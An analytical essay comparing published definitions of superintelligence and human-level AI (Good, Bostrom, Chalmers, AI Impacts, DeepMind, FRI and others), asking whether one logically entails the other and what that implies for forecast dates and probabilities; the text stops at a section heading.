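# Does superintelligence imply human-level AI? The logical order of the definitions

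## The definitions and what it means for one to entail another

Researchers use two milestones to forecast AI progress: human-level AI and superintelligence. Human-level AI is, roughly, a machine that can do people's intellectual work about as well as they can. Superintelligence is a machine that does such work far better. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) trace polls about the timing back to the early 1970s, when Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists how many years it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence. Later polls have also covered superintelligence, and forecasters usually assume that it will come after human-level AI.

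Chalmers's definitions in *The Singularity* (2010) make it more or less true by definition that superintelligence implies human-level AI. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his name for superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He also assumed that a single measure gives every system an intelligence value, so any system that scores high enough for AI++ also scores high enough for AI.

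Chalmers called the assumption a simplification, since some people deny that intelligence is one measurable property. Most published definitions don't rely on it. They specify a range of tasks, a group of humans for comparison and a degree of superiority, so whether superintelligence implies human-level AI depends on which definitions one uses. Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence covers "virtually all" domains, for instance, whereas the definition of human-level AI in a well-known series of surveys covers "every task". A machine that far outperforms people at everything except one task would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but not human-level AI by the surveys' definition.

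### Eleven published wordings

A superintelligence wording is any published definition of AI that clearly exceeds humans, whatever term its author used. The oldest one here, from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), compares the machine with "any man however clever". Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared superintelligence with "the best human brains". He left open whether it was conscious and what it was made of (a digital computer, networked computers, cultured brain tissue), but he excluded companies and the scientific community. He wrote that these can do things no single person can, but that they are not intellects and do much worse than one brain in many fields; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

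Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence gives a different definition, which Bostrom offered as tentative and which Müller and Bostrom quote. It refers only to "humans", not to the best brains. People mix the two definitions up. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed 193 fellows of the American Association for AI about when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question used the best-brains definition but credited it to the book. Fellows who remembered the book may therefore have applied a different standard from those who read only the question.

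Müller and Bostrom wrote two definitions for a poll sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They wanted a behavioural definition, and they avoided the phrase "human-level" because it tends to provoke resistance. Instead they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it in terms of professions and "a typical human". For superintelligence they kept the professions and raised the comparison to "every human". One expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have done better to specify "most", which could mean most professions on a list or the professions in which most people work.

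A human-level wording is any published definition of AI that matches humans. An early one comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), which collected 35 questionnaires at a Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) conference in Oxford, with the definition printed at the top of the form. The surveys of the research group AI Impacts use a much stricter definition. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues put it to researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* uses the same wording, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the 2023 questions match those of 2022 and 2016.

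The abbreviation HLMI therefore has three meanings. Sandberg and Bostrom used it for "human-level machine intelligence". Müller and Bostrom and the AI Impacts surveys both used it for "high-level machine intelligence", but defined that term differently. Müller and Bostrom called Sandberg and Bostrom's question about dates quite similar to their own and compared the answers. The two questions differ only in how they define HLMI. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition covers virtually all cognitive tasks, while Müller and Bostrom's covers most professions.

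The last two sources are from 2026. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define both milestones, as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). They raise the questions "on what tasks?" and "compared to which humans?", but leave detailed answers out of scope and give informal descriptions instead. Their ASI has to outperform large collectives of human experts, judged by the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. As an illustration, they picture tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They limit the technology because people with unlimited technology could build an ASI first and let it do the task. The most exact definition of all is the human-level one in *Experts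 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wrote for a standing panel of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records.

| No. | Label | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good's machine | Good | A machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" |
| 2 | Best-brains wording | Bostrom | An intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field"; the fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills |
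| 3 | Bostrom 2014 | Bostrom's book, in Müller and Bostrom | An intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" |
| 4 | Every-human wording | Müller and Bostrom | Machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" |
| 5 | AI++ | Chalmers | "AI of far greater than human level": say, at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse |
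| 6 | DeepMind ASI | Genewein and colleagues | An artificial general intelligence that "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives on virtually all tasks", across the domains of human activity |
| 7 | FHI 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | A machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", among them tasks that call for scientific creativity, common sense or social skills |
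| 8 | Müller–Bostrom HLMI | Müller and Bostrom | A machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ..." |
| 9 | AI Impacts HLMI | Grace and colleagues | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers"; aspects where being human is itself the advantage do not count, and feasibility is enough without adoption |
| 10 | DeepMind AGI | Genewein and colleagues | "median human-level on most 'cognitive' tasks" |
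| 11 | FRI AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | A commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" (by 2025 performance), on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, for at most five times the cost of equivalent human labour |

### Five slots

Most of these definitions have the same five parts. The quantifier is the word for how many things the machine must cover ("most", "virtually all" or "every"). The domain is the set of things being counted, such as professions, fields or cognitive tasks. FRI AGI has two nested quantifiers, since the machine has to succeed in every non-physical occupation but only on 90% of the tasks within each.

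Two definitions can differ only in their domain. Besides HLMI, Grace and colleagues defined "full automation of labor", which has the same comparison with human workers and the same conditions about cost and unaided machines, but covers all occupations instead of all tasks. They call the relation between tasks and occupations debatable. An occupation could be seen as a bundle of tasks or as one large task.

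The baseline is the group of humans the machine is compared with. In the table, it rises from a typical or median person, through the 90th-percentile professional and the best brains, to a large body of experts. The margin is whether the machine must match the baseline, exceed it, or greatly exceed it. Any other requirement is a side condition, such as that the machine costs less than a worker, works unaided, is sold, or, in the best-brains definition, is an intellect.

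Here are the slots for the two wordings behind the puzzle about the one stubborn task:

| Slot | Bostrom 2014 | AI Impacts HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | virtually all | every |
| Domain | "domains of interest", cognitive performance only | tasks, minus aspects where being human is itself the advantage |
| Baseline | "humans", no further detail | "human workers", no further detail |
| Margin | greatly exceeds | better, by any amount |
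| Side conditions | an intellect | cheaper than human workers; unaided; feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it |

Some of these definitions are vague. "Humans" might mean average humans or the best ones, and "of interest" doesn't specify whose interest counts. "Human workers" might mean the people who now do the job or the best people who could. Anyone comparing two definitions has to choose how to interpret such terms, and that choice can change whether one definition entails the other.

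Two of the sources describe intelligence by a score, which changes how the quantifier slot works. AI++ has no quantifier because Chalmers assumed that one number sums up how intelligent a system is. Genewein and colleagues use "most" and "virtually all", but they draw inspiration from the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. An average lets very high performance on some tasks make up for failure on others, which a definition that says "every" does not allow. They say they do not use the score literally, so their "virtually all" is better read as an ordinary quantifier, though a loose one.

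Paraphrasing also changes the slots. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post sets the baseline at the 90th-percentile professional and the share of tasks at 90%. A footnote to the same post restates the definition as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which raises the baseline to the best human and makes the share of tasks less precise. The main text's version is the right one for a comparison, but a reader who knows only the footnote would have a harder milestone in mind.

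### Entailment

One statement entails another if the second is true in every possible case where the first is true. A possible case is any situation one can describe without contradiction, however unlikely. A definition of superintelligence therefore entails a definition of human-level AI if every possible machine that fits the first also fits the second. A single coherent counterexample disproves the entailment, even if no engineer would ever build the machine it describes.

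Good's paper contains an example of entailment. His machine surpasses people at all intellectual activities, and designing machines is one of those activities, so his machine surpasses people at designing machines. Accepting the premises and denying the conclusion would be a contradiction. In the passage that Chalmers quotes, Good then wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", with each machine designing a better one. This is a prediction rather than an entailment, because a nuclear war might come first, or the machine's owners might forbid it to design anything. Chalmers called such events "defeaters" and restated the prediction so that it holds only in their absence.

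Müller and Bostrom made the same distinction in passing, remarking that HLMI in their sense "very likely implies" the ability to pass a classic Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. They were right to say "very likely" rather than claim an entailment, since one can describe a machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person but still gives itself away in small talk.

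Chalmers argues that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Those are forecasts about what machines and their makers will do. The question about definitions goes the other way, from the existence of a superintelligence to the existence of human-level AI. Someone who dismisses the idea of an intelligence explosion can still accept that AI++ entails AI, because that follows from the scale alone.

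If nearly all the ways of building a superintelligence pass through human-level AI, then human-level AI will very probably not come after superintelligence, even if the definitions don't entail this order. This gives some force to the objection that the test is too strict to be useful to forecasters, who care about what will probably happen and learn little from a far-fetched machine with one odd gap. But informed people can differ on that judgement about technology, whereas an entailment would settle the order for all of them. The two kinds of support also put different limits on a forecaster's probabilities, which can be worked out exactly.

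The test still works for definitions that use vague words such as "most", "greatly" and "typical", but one has to choose a reading of those words before looking for a counterexample. A word that appears in both definitions should normally have the same meaning in each. If an entailment holds on one reasonable reading and fails on another, the verdict has to include the reading it depends on.

### From entailment to dates and probabilities

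Let S be a superintelligence wording and H a human-level wording, and suppose that S entails H at every moment. On the day the first machine that fits S exists, a machine that fits H exists too, because the S-machine is one. So the first date of H is that day or some earlier day. Writing T(S) and T(H) for the first dates, and treating "never" as later than every year:

T(H) ≤ T(S)

The phrase "at every moment" matters because baselines can change. FRI AGI uses the performance of professionals in 2025, whereas other wordings compare the machine with people as they are at the time, and people become more capable with better tools and textbooks. An S that entails H today might not entail it later if one baseline rose and the other stayed fixed.

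The rule allows the two dates to be equal. The first machine to fit H might also fit S, in which case the gap is zero. So even a perfect entailment shows only that superintelligence does not come before human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, which makes a short gap easier to imagine. Under their own definition of ASI, which requires outperforming tens of thousands of experts, a gap of zero is still possible but harder to imagine.

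Probabilities inherit the order. Every possible future in which S has arrived by year t is also a future in which H has arrived by year t, so the futures with S are a subset of the futures with H, and a subset cannot be more probable than the whole:

P(S by year t) ≤ P(H by year t), for every t

The same goes for quantiles, the years by which a forecaster's probability reaches 10%, 50% or any other mark. By the year the probability of S reaches 50%, the probability of H is at least 50%, so the median date of S is at least as late as the median date of H.

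The figures in the next two tables are invented. The first forecaster obeys the rule:

| By year | P(H) | P(S) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 5% |
| 2040 | 30% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 25% |
| 2100 | 80% | 30% |

H reaches 50% in 2050, and S does not reach it by 2100 at all. The second forecaster gives the same probabilities for H but different ones for S:

| By year | P(H) | P(S) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 5% |
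| 2040 | 30% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 55% |
| 2100 | 80% | 60% |

Three of the four rows are consistent with S entailing H. The row for 2050 is inconsistent with it because it implies at least a 5% chance of a future with a superintelligence but no human-level AI.

Without an entailment the limit is softer. The probability of S by year t can exceed the probability of H by year t, but by no more than the probability of the odd futures themselves:

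P(S by t) ≤ P(H by t) + P(S by t, but not H by t)

If one definition entails the other, the last term is zero for every forecaster. A forecaster who considers such futures possible but unlikely, and gives them 2%, can put S up to two percentage points above H without contradiction. The second forecaster would need to give them at least 5% in 2050, which is coherent if the two wordings allow them.

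When median dates are conditional on a milestone arriving, their order does not show whether a forecaster obeys the rule. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the year in which most panelists would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. Suppose the first forecaster answered questions of this form about both H and S. Given that H arrives by 2100, the chance that it has arrived by 2040 is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. For S it is 20 out of 30, or about 67%. The conditional median therefore falls before 2040 for S and after 2040 for H, even though this forecaster obeys the rule in every row. The assumption excludes 70% of the futures for S but only 20% for H, so the two medians describe different sets of futures.

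If every member of a panel dates S no earlier than H, the panel's median for S is also no earlier than its median for H, provided that the same people answered both questions. If different people answered, this order is not guaranteed. Grace and colleagues gave many of their questions only to random subsets of the respondents, to keep the survey short. The medians for two milestones given to different subsets could therefore fall in an impossible order by chance, even if no respondent contradicted themselves.

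## How many tasks: "most", "virtually all" and "every"

A machine can do virtually all the tasks on a list and still fail one of them, so "virtually all" does not entail "every". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) adopts Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence and illustrates it with a hypothetical radar chart of 20 domains, in which the superintelligence outperforms a human in all but three. Some people would not call 17 out of 20, or 85%, "virtually all". But a machine that outperformed people in 999 domains out of 1,000 would still fall short of a definition of human-level AI that covers "every" domain.

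A few pages later, Sotos argues that very capable biotechnology software must exist before a superintelligence does, because a superintelligence has to excel in "all domains of interest". This phrase leaves out Bostrom's "virtually", and the argument fails if the word is restored. If biotechnology is one of the three exceptions, a superintelligence could exist without any such software. Even with "all", Sotos could conclude only that the software comes no later than the superintelligence, because the superintelligence might itself be the first program to master biotechnology.

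*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) models a definition of intelligent machines on Good's, but similarly loosens it, replacing "all the intellectual activities" with "many, if not all". A machine could manage many of these activities but fewer than half.

Suppose that two definitions cover the same list of tasks, and that any performance good enough for the superintelligence definition is also good enough for the human-level one. Let "most" mean more than half, and "virtually all" some fixed share well above half. Whether superintelligence then entails human-level AI depends only on the two quantifiers:

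| Superintelligence covers | Human-level AI covers "every" task | Human-level AI covers "virtually all" | Human-level AI covers "most" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "every" task | entailed | entailed | entailed |
| "virtually all" | not entailed | entailed | entailed |
| "most" | not entailed | not entailed | entailed |

A superintelligence that meets Bostrom's "virtually all" standard would also meet a definition of human-level AI that requires "most" tasks, but it might not meet one that requires "every" task. Both kinds of definition are in current use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale of generality by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The top level requires "the entire suite of human cognitive tasks across all domains", so the superintelligence on Sotos's chart would not reach that level if it were below human level in any of its three weak domains.

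### Whole lists and parts of lists

Two definitions often cover different lists of tasks, and sometimes one list is part of the other. A machine that does every task on the longer list also does every task on the shorter one. For example, a machine that does every cognitive task does every cognitive task of a lawyer. Yampolskiy (2020) reasons this way in *Human ≠ AGI*. He defines a general AI as one that can learn anything learnable, and argues that humans can learn only some of those things. A general AI in his sense can therefore learn everything that humans can. This inference is valid even if his definition of "general" is far too demanding.

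"Virtually all" and "most" don't carry over, because the failures may all lie in the part. How much of the part the machine must still do depends on the part's size. Write D for the whole list, C for the part, and |D| and |C| for the number of tasks in each. Suppose the machine succeeds on at least a share 1 − ε of D, where ε is a small number such as 0.02. It then fails at most ε|D| tasks. In the worst case all those failures lie in C, which leaves at least |C| − ε|D| successes there. Dividing by |C| gives the bound:

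share of C that the machine does ≥ 1 − ε|D| / |C|

If the right-hand side is zero or less, the machine may fail the whole of C.

Take a list of 1,000 tasks and a machine that fails 20 of them, so that ε is 2%:

| Tasks in the part | Most failures it can contain | Share the machine must still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the whole list) | 20 | 98% |
| 400 | 20 | 95% |
| 100 | 20 | 80% |
| 40 | 20 | 50% |
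| 20 | 20 | 0% |

The bound guarantees success on more than half of a part only if the part has more than 40 tasks, since a part of exactly 40 could contain 20 successes and 20 failures. The machine may fail every task in a part of 20. The bound doesn't guarantee "every" for a part of any size. A longer list doesn't help if the percentages stay the same. With a million tasks and 2% failures, the machine could fail every task in a part of 20,000. Success on D also guarantees nothing about tasks in C that aren't in D, such as carpentry when D is cognitive work.

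This is a worst case, but tasks are not independent of each other. A machine that lacks some ability fails the tasks that need it, and those tasks may make up most of a profession. If the 20 failures instead fell at random among the 1,000 tasks, a part of 100 would contain two on average, and the chance of their exactly filling a given part of 20 would be less than one in 10^41. A forecaster could in practice ignore the worst case if failures were random in this way.

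### What counts as one item

If 50 professions each have 19 tasks of their own and all share one more, such as remembering from week to week what one has learned on the job, there are 951 different tasks. A machine that fails only the shared task can do 950 of them, or 99.9%. But if practising a profession requires doing all its tasks, the machine can't practise any of the 50.

Compare it with a machine that can do the common task but fails the 19 special tasks of one profession:

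| What one counts | Fails the common task | Fails one profession's own 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks done | 950 of 951 (99.9%) | 932 of 951 (98.0%) |
| Professions completed in full | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Professions with at least 90% of their tasks done | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

A superintelligence definition that counts tasks may therefore not entail a human-level definition that counts professions, even if the first covers 99.9% of tasks and the second requires only "most" professions. The last row uses the nested quantifiers of FRI AGI. Under these, the machine that can't complete any profession passes because it does 19 of the 20 tasks in each, while the machine that completes 49 professions fails because of the fiftieth.

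Müller and Bostrom conceded that their own "most" could refer to professions or to the people who work in them. Suppose there are 100 professions and the 30 largest employ 70% of all workers. A machine that can do only the other 70 covers most professions, but the work of only 30% of workers. The ambiguity doesn't undermine an entailment between two definitions as long as "most" refers to the same thing in both. If it refers to professions in one and workers in the other, a machine can satisfy "most" in the first without satisfying it in the second.

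It is also unclear where one task or domain ends and the next begins. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" can't serve as a theoretical definition, partly because there is no canonical distribution of tasks and no agreed way to add abilities up. On Sotos's chart, splitting each of the three exceptions into ten narrower domains would leave the same superintelligence ahead in 17 of 47 domains (36%), while merging the three into one would put it ahead in 17 of 18 (94%). "Every" is less sensitive to such choices, provided that mastering a domain means mastering all the narrower ones inside it. Even without a canonical list, "virtually all" still entails "most" if both definitions use the same list, however arbitrary.

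Forecasters' answers also seem to depend on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. By the definitions in the AI Impacts surveys, full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation, whether an occupation is a bundle of tasks or one large task. Yet the median forecasts are 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. The report explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey question was about feasibility, not adoption. Respondents may have considered combining the tasks of a job a separate skill and left it out when they thought about tasks, or the word "occupation"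 may have brought harder cases to mind.

### Average scores

Some definitions don't count successes at all. They give a system a score on each task and take an average. For n tasks with scores s and weights w that add up to one, the average is

A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The Legg–Hutter score is a weighted average of this kind over all computable tasks. Tasks with lower Kolmogorov complexity get more weight. A task's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

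A machine can outperform humans on average and still be below human level on some tasks, or even on most. Suppose there are ten equally weighted tasks, each scored from 0 to 100, and a human scores 50 on every one. A machine that scores 100 on nine tasks and 0 on the tenth averages 90. If the tasks are harder and the human scores only 20 on each, a machine that scores 100 on three and 0 on seven still has the higher average, 30 against 20.

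A very high average can rule such gaps out. In the version where the human scores 50, any task on which the machine scores less than 50 takes more than five points off its average. An average of 95 or more therefore guarantees human level on all ten. More generally, a score of s on a task with weight w costs the average w(100 − s) points, and the total cost is 100 − A, so

s ≥ 100 − (100 − A) / w

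An average score guarantees less about a task when that task has a smaller weight. With 1,000 equally weighted tasks, a system can average 95 and score zero on any one of them. The Legg–Hutter score covers infinitely many tasks, nearly all with tiny weights, so a system can pass a threshold short of the maximum and still fail completely on complex tasks.

An average over all computable tasks includes many that no person cares about. Yampolskiy used this to argue that, by such an average, the AI of 2020 was already smarter than any human, which he called a "somewhat controversial result". He imagined a single agent that combined the translation, game-playing and other programs of the time, since no single human can do all of those things. Few people would have called that agent a superintelligence or used it for most jobs. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all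 computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. Even then, a strong result on one relevant task could offset a failure on another.

A threshold on an average score amounts to "every" if it is set at the maximum. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a standard theory of human intelligence, they divide cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. Each domain contributes up to 10% to an "AGI score", and AGI requires 100%, so a system must get full marks in every domain. They warn that a system could score 90% with a zero on long-term memory storage and suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'".

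*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore reads this definition as requiring parity across the full profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which a system must score above the median of a human sample on each of ten cognitive faculties. Because the test uses an overall score for each faculty, a system could pass on "attention" or "reasoning" while failing some tasks within it, so passing on every faculty doesn't entail passing on every task.

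*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows how much the method of averaging matters. It applies a family of means to the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. A number p controls how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. At p = 1, the mean is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and in the limit the result is the score of the weakest domain.

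| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Weakest domain (the limit) | 0% | 0% |

The 58% is one percentage point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give. The 16% depends on how Fourati handled zeros. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, which would have made the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number.

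The bottom row corresponds to "every", because the weakest domain reaches human level exactly when all of them do. Fourati considers it impractical as a measure of progress, since it changes only when the weakest domain improves. He prefers to average the results for p between −1 and 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. That seems reasonable for tracking progress, but it doesn't affect whether one definition entails another, because a definition of human-level AI with "every" still excludes any machine that is below human level in even one domain.

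### Uneven profiles

Researchers call an uneven pattern of abilities "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) takes the term from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The paper adds that failures are often local and hard to predict. For example, a model can answer one question correctly and then confidently give a wrong answer to a similar one. A few successes in a domain are therefore weak evidence that a machine can do every task in it.

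For example, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) estimated the capabilities of several AI systems along eight dimensions. Google's two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates. Across the systems, semantic memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest dimensions. The weakest included action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. These rankings compare the dimensions with one another, so a low rank doesn't by itself mean below human level, and newer models may differ. The order was largely the same across systems, which suggests that weaknesses are concentrated in particular areas rather than random. That makes the worst case of the coverage bound more plausible, though it doesn't show that any system comes close to it.

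*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists findings against the general rule that a much more capable machine keeps every ability of a weaker one: larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, and giving a model more computation for its reasoning can lower its accuracy. Genewein and colleagues also expect that ability profiles may be jagged relative to humans, even though the Legg–Hutter score rises smoothly with computing power under ideal algorithms. None of this is direct evidence about superintelligence, but it removes one reason for thinking that overall superiority must bring superiority at every task.

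A stronger objection is that abilities depend on each other. Fourati cites evidence that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and that limits on working memory hold back reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that complex tasks rarely use a single domain. If that holds for machines, a superintelligence is unlikely to have a large gap in its abilities. GPT-5 shows that machines needn't follow the human pattern, since it received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing despite its zero for memory storage. But full marks only required matching a well-educated adult, often on simple tests. It is much harder to imagine a machine that greatly exceeds people at scientific research but can't remember what it found out last week.

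Anyone who offers a counterexample to an entailment must therefore choose the exception carefully. If other tasks contain the failed task as a part, the machine fails those too, and may no longer be able to do "virtually all" tasks. A more isolated task, such as judging the rhythm of a melody, makes a safer example. Workarounds can also change whether a task counts as failed. Users can partly make up for a model's missing long-term memory by giving it a very long text to work from, and a definition based on performance has to count the task as done if this succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as a source of illusory generality, and argue that this one fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

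### Whether the exceptions are only trivial

A defender of the usual order can reply that Bostrom's "virtually all" only keeps critics from disqualifying a superintelligence over a silly task, such as guessing which number a particular child is thinking of. On this view, a superintelligence can do every task that matters, so it also counts as human-level AI.

If "virtually all" leaves out only trivial tasks, superintelligence entails human-level AI only if the human-level definition leaves out the same tasks. "Every task" includes trivial ones. AI Impacts HLMI makes an exception only for aspects of a task where being human is itself the advantage. If the exceptions to "virtually all" were exactly those aspects, the quantifiers would no longer block the entailment. They would also match if one read "every task" as loosely as "virtually all" and ignored the same trivial tasks in both. That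 reading is fair, since the definitions were not written for logicians. But both definitions then cover every non-trivial task, so the entailment depends on "every".

The defender also needs a test of triviality that doesn't depend on what the machine is bad at. Being a small share of the list doesn't make a task trivial, because the common task in the professions example is only one of 951, but failing it blocks every profession. Economic value would be a better test, though people may still care about a task with little market value, such as comforting a friend. A plausible test would be based on both whether anyone needs the task for its own sake and how many other tasks depend on it.

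Bostrom's wording gives this reading little support. His definition covers virtually all domains "of interest", which already excludes the domains nobody cares about, so the natural reading of "virtually" is that it allows exceptions among the rest. Sotos evidently took it to allow three whole domains as exceptions. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Bostrom's definition in a list of AI types, and they introduce the list by saying that some types "can arrive before or after AGI". They don't argue this for superintelligence in particular, and the list oddly includes AGI itself, but nothing in their own definition conflicts with the claim. A defender can still insist on the stricter reading, but must then deny that the machine on Sotos's chart is a superintelligence if even one of its three exceptions matters.

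A superintelligence may well soon fill the gaps in its own abilities, since it would be far better than people at designing machines. But this is a prediction, like Good's intelligence explosion, and it allows at least a short period in which the superintelligence still has those gaps.

AI Impacts HLMI refers to "unaided machines" in the plural, which could mean that one machine does every task or that each task has some machine that does it. On the second reading, a superintelligence that fails one task and a simple program that does only that task would together satisfy "every". Superintelligence still wouldn't entail HLMI, because the simple program might not exist. The second reading also makes "every" much easier to satisfy without a superintelligence. Sotos uses "savant" for software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator, and twenty savants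 with one domain each would cover his whole chart, though none of them would be generally intelligent.

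## Which humans, and by how much

Even a superintelligence that covers every task required for human-level AI can fall short of human-level AI if the two definitions use different people as the baseline. Baselines range from weak to strong: a typical person, a typical practitioner, a professional at the 90th percentile, the best human in the field, and a large group of experts. A machine that beats a strong baseline at a task also beats every weaker one. If it scores 90 at translating contracts and the best translator scores 85, it also beats the average translator, who scores 60. The reverse doesn't follow, because a machine that scores 65 beats the average translator but not the best.

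This order may not strictly hold at either end. A practitioner may do no better than anyone else at a task where training makes no difference, such as predicting coin tosses. A group may do worse than its best member, although the group in DeepMind ASI can rely on that member whenever that works better.

Some definitions of human-level AI use a stronger baseline than some definitions of superintelligence. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a survey of 2,000 Americans, compares machines with "the median human". But Sarma and colleagues list "Top human-Expert Dominating AI" (TED-AI) among definitions of AGI, which must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues say that a system that matches but does not exceed experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

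| Baseline | Human-level wordings | Superintelligence wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Typical person | GovAI's survey; Müller–Bostrom HLMI, on one reading | Bostrom 2014, if "humans" means typical people |
| Typical practitioner | Müller–Bostrom HLMI, on another reading | |
| 90th-percentile professional | FRI AGI | |
| Best human in each field | TED-AI | Good's machine; best-brains wording; Bostrom 2014, if "humans" includes the best |
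| Large expert group | | DeepMind ASI |

### "Humans" and "the best human brains"

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence names "the best human brains", while his 2014 definition says only "humans". Chess shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a typical player has a rating of 1,000, a machine 1,800 and the champion 2,800, and that a professional at the 90th percentile has 2,600. All four numbers are invented. The Elo system, the usual way of rating chess players, converts a difference in ratings into an expected score per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw:

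expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − machine's rating) / 400))

| Opponent | Rating | Machine's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical player | 1,000 | 99% |
| 90th-percentile professional | 2,600 | 1% |
| Champion | 2,800 | 0.3% |

The machine greatly exceeds typical players but would score only about three points against the champion in a thousand games. If it compared similarly with people in virtually all other domains, it would be a superintelligence by the 2014 definition when "humans" means typical people. It would still not meet any definition of human-level AI that requires expert performance, such as TED-AI or FRI AGI.

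Few people would call such a machine a superintelligence, and there is good evidence that Bostrom wouldn't either. Müller and Bostrom quote the 2014 definition and then, in their own question about superintelligence, ask about a machine that surpasses "every human", so the stronger reading is probably the intended one. The word "humans" alone doesn't make this clear, and other authors interpret it for themselves. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) defines superintelligence as far exceeding "the best human brains in virtually all domains", which combines Bostrom's 1998 baseline with his 2014 quantifier.

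*AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to enhance human intellect, quotes the 2014 definition and says that superintelligence in the strict sense entails a form of AGI. If "humans" means typical people, the claim is plausible for AGI at that level, but the chess machine is a counterexample to it for AGI at expert level.

OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, also doesn't specify which humans. The choice matters because a system that does accounting better than a typical person would be of little use to a firm that can hire an accountant. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, also criticise the definition for reducing a scientific and social goal to economic value.

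Humans also differ in abilities that many people think of as universal. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) gives the example of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and says that it doesn't allow a direct comparison with humans because some people don't have it. This is a problem for a definition that says only "humans", but less of a problem for one that names the median adult, whose performance a test could measure.

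*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human performance as the natural reference point, on the grounds that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities. It proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new tasks, including tasks people can't do. But calling a system's adaptability "superhuman" still compares it with how fast people learn, and a trained chemist learns a new laboratory method much faster than a random adult.

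### A typical human in a profession

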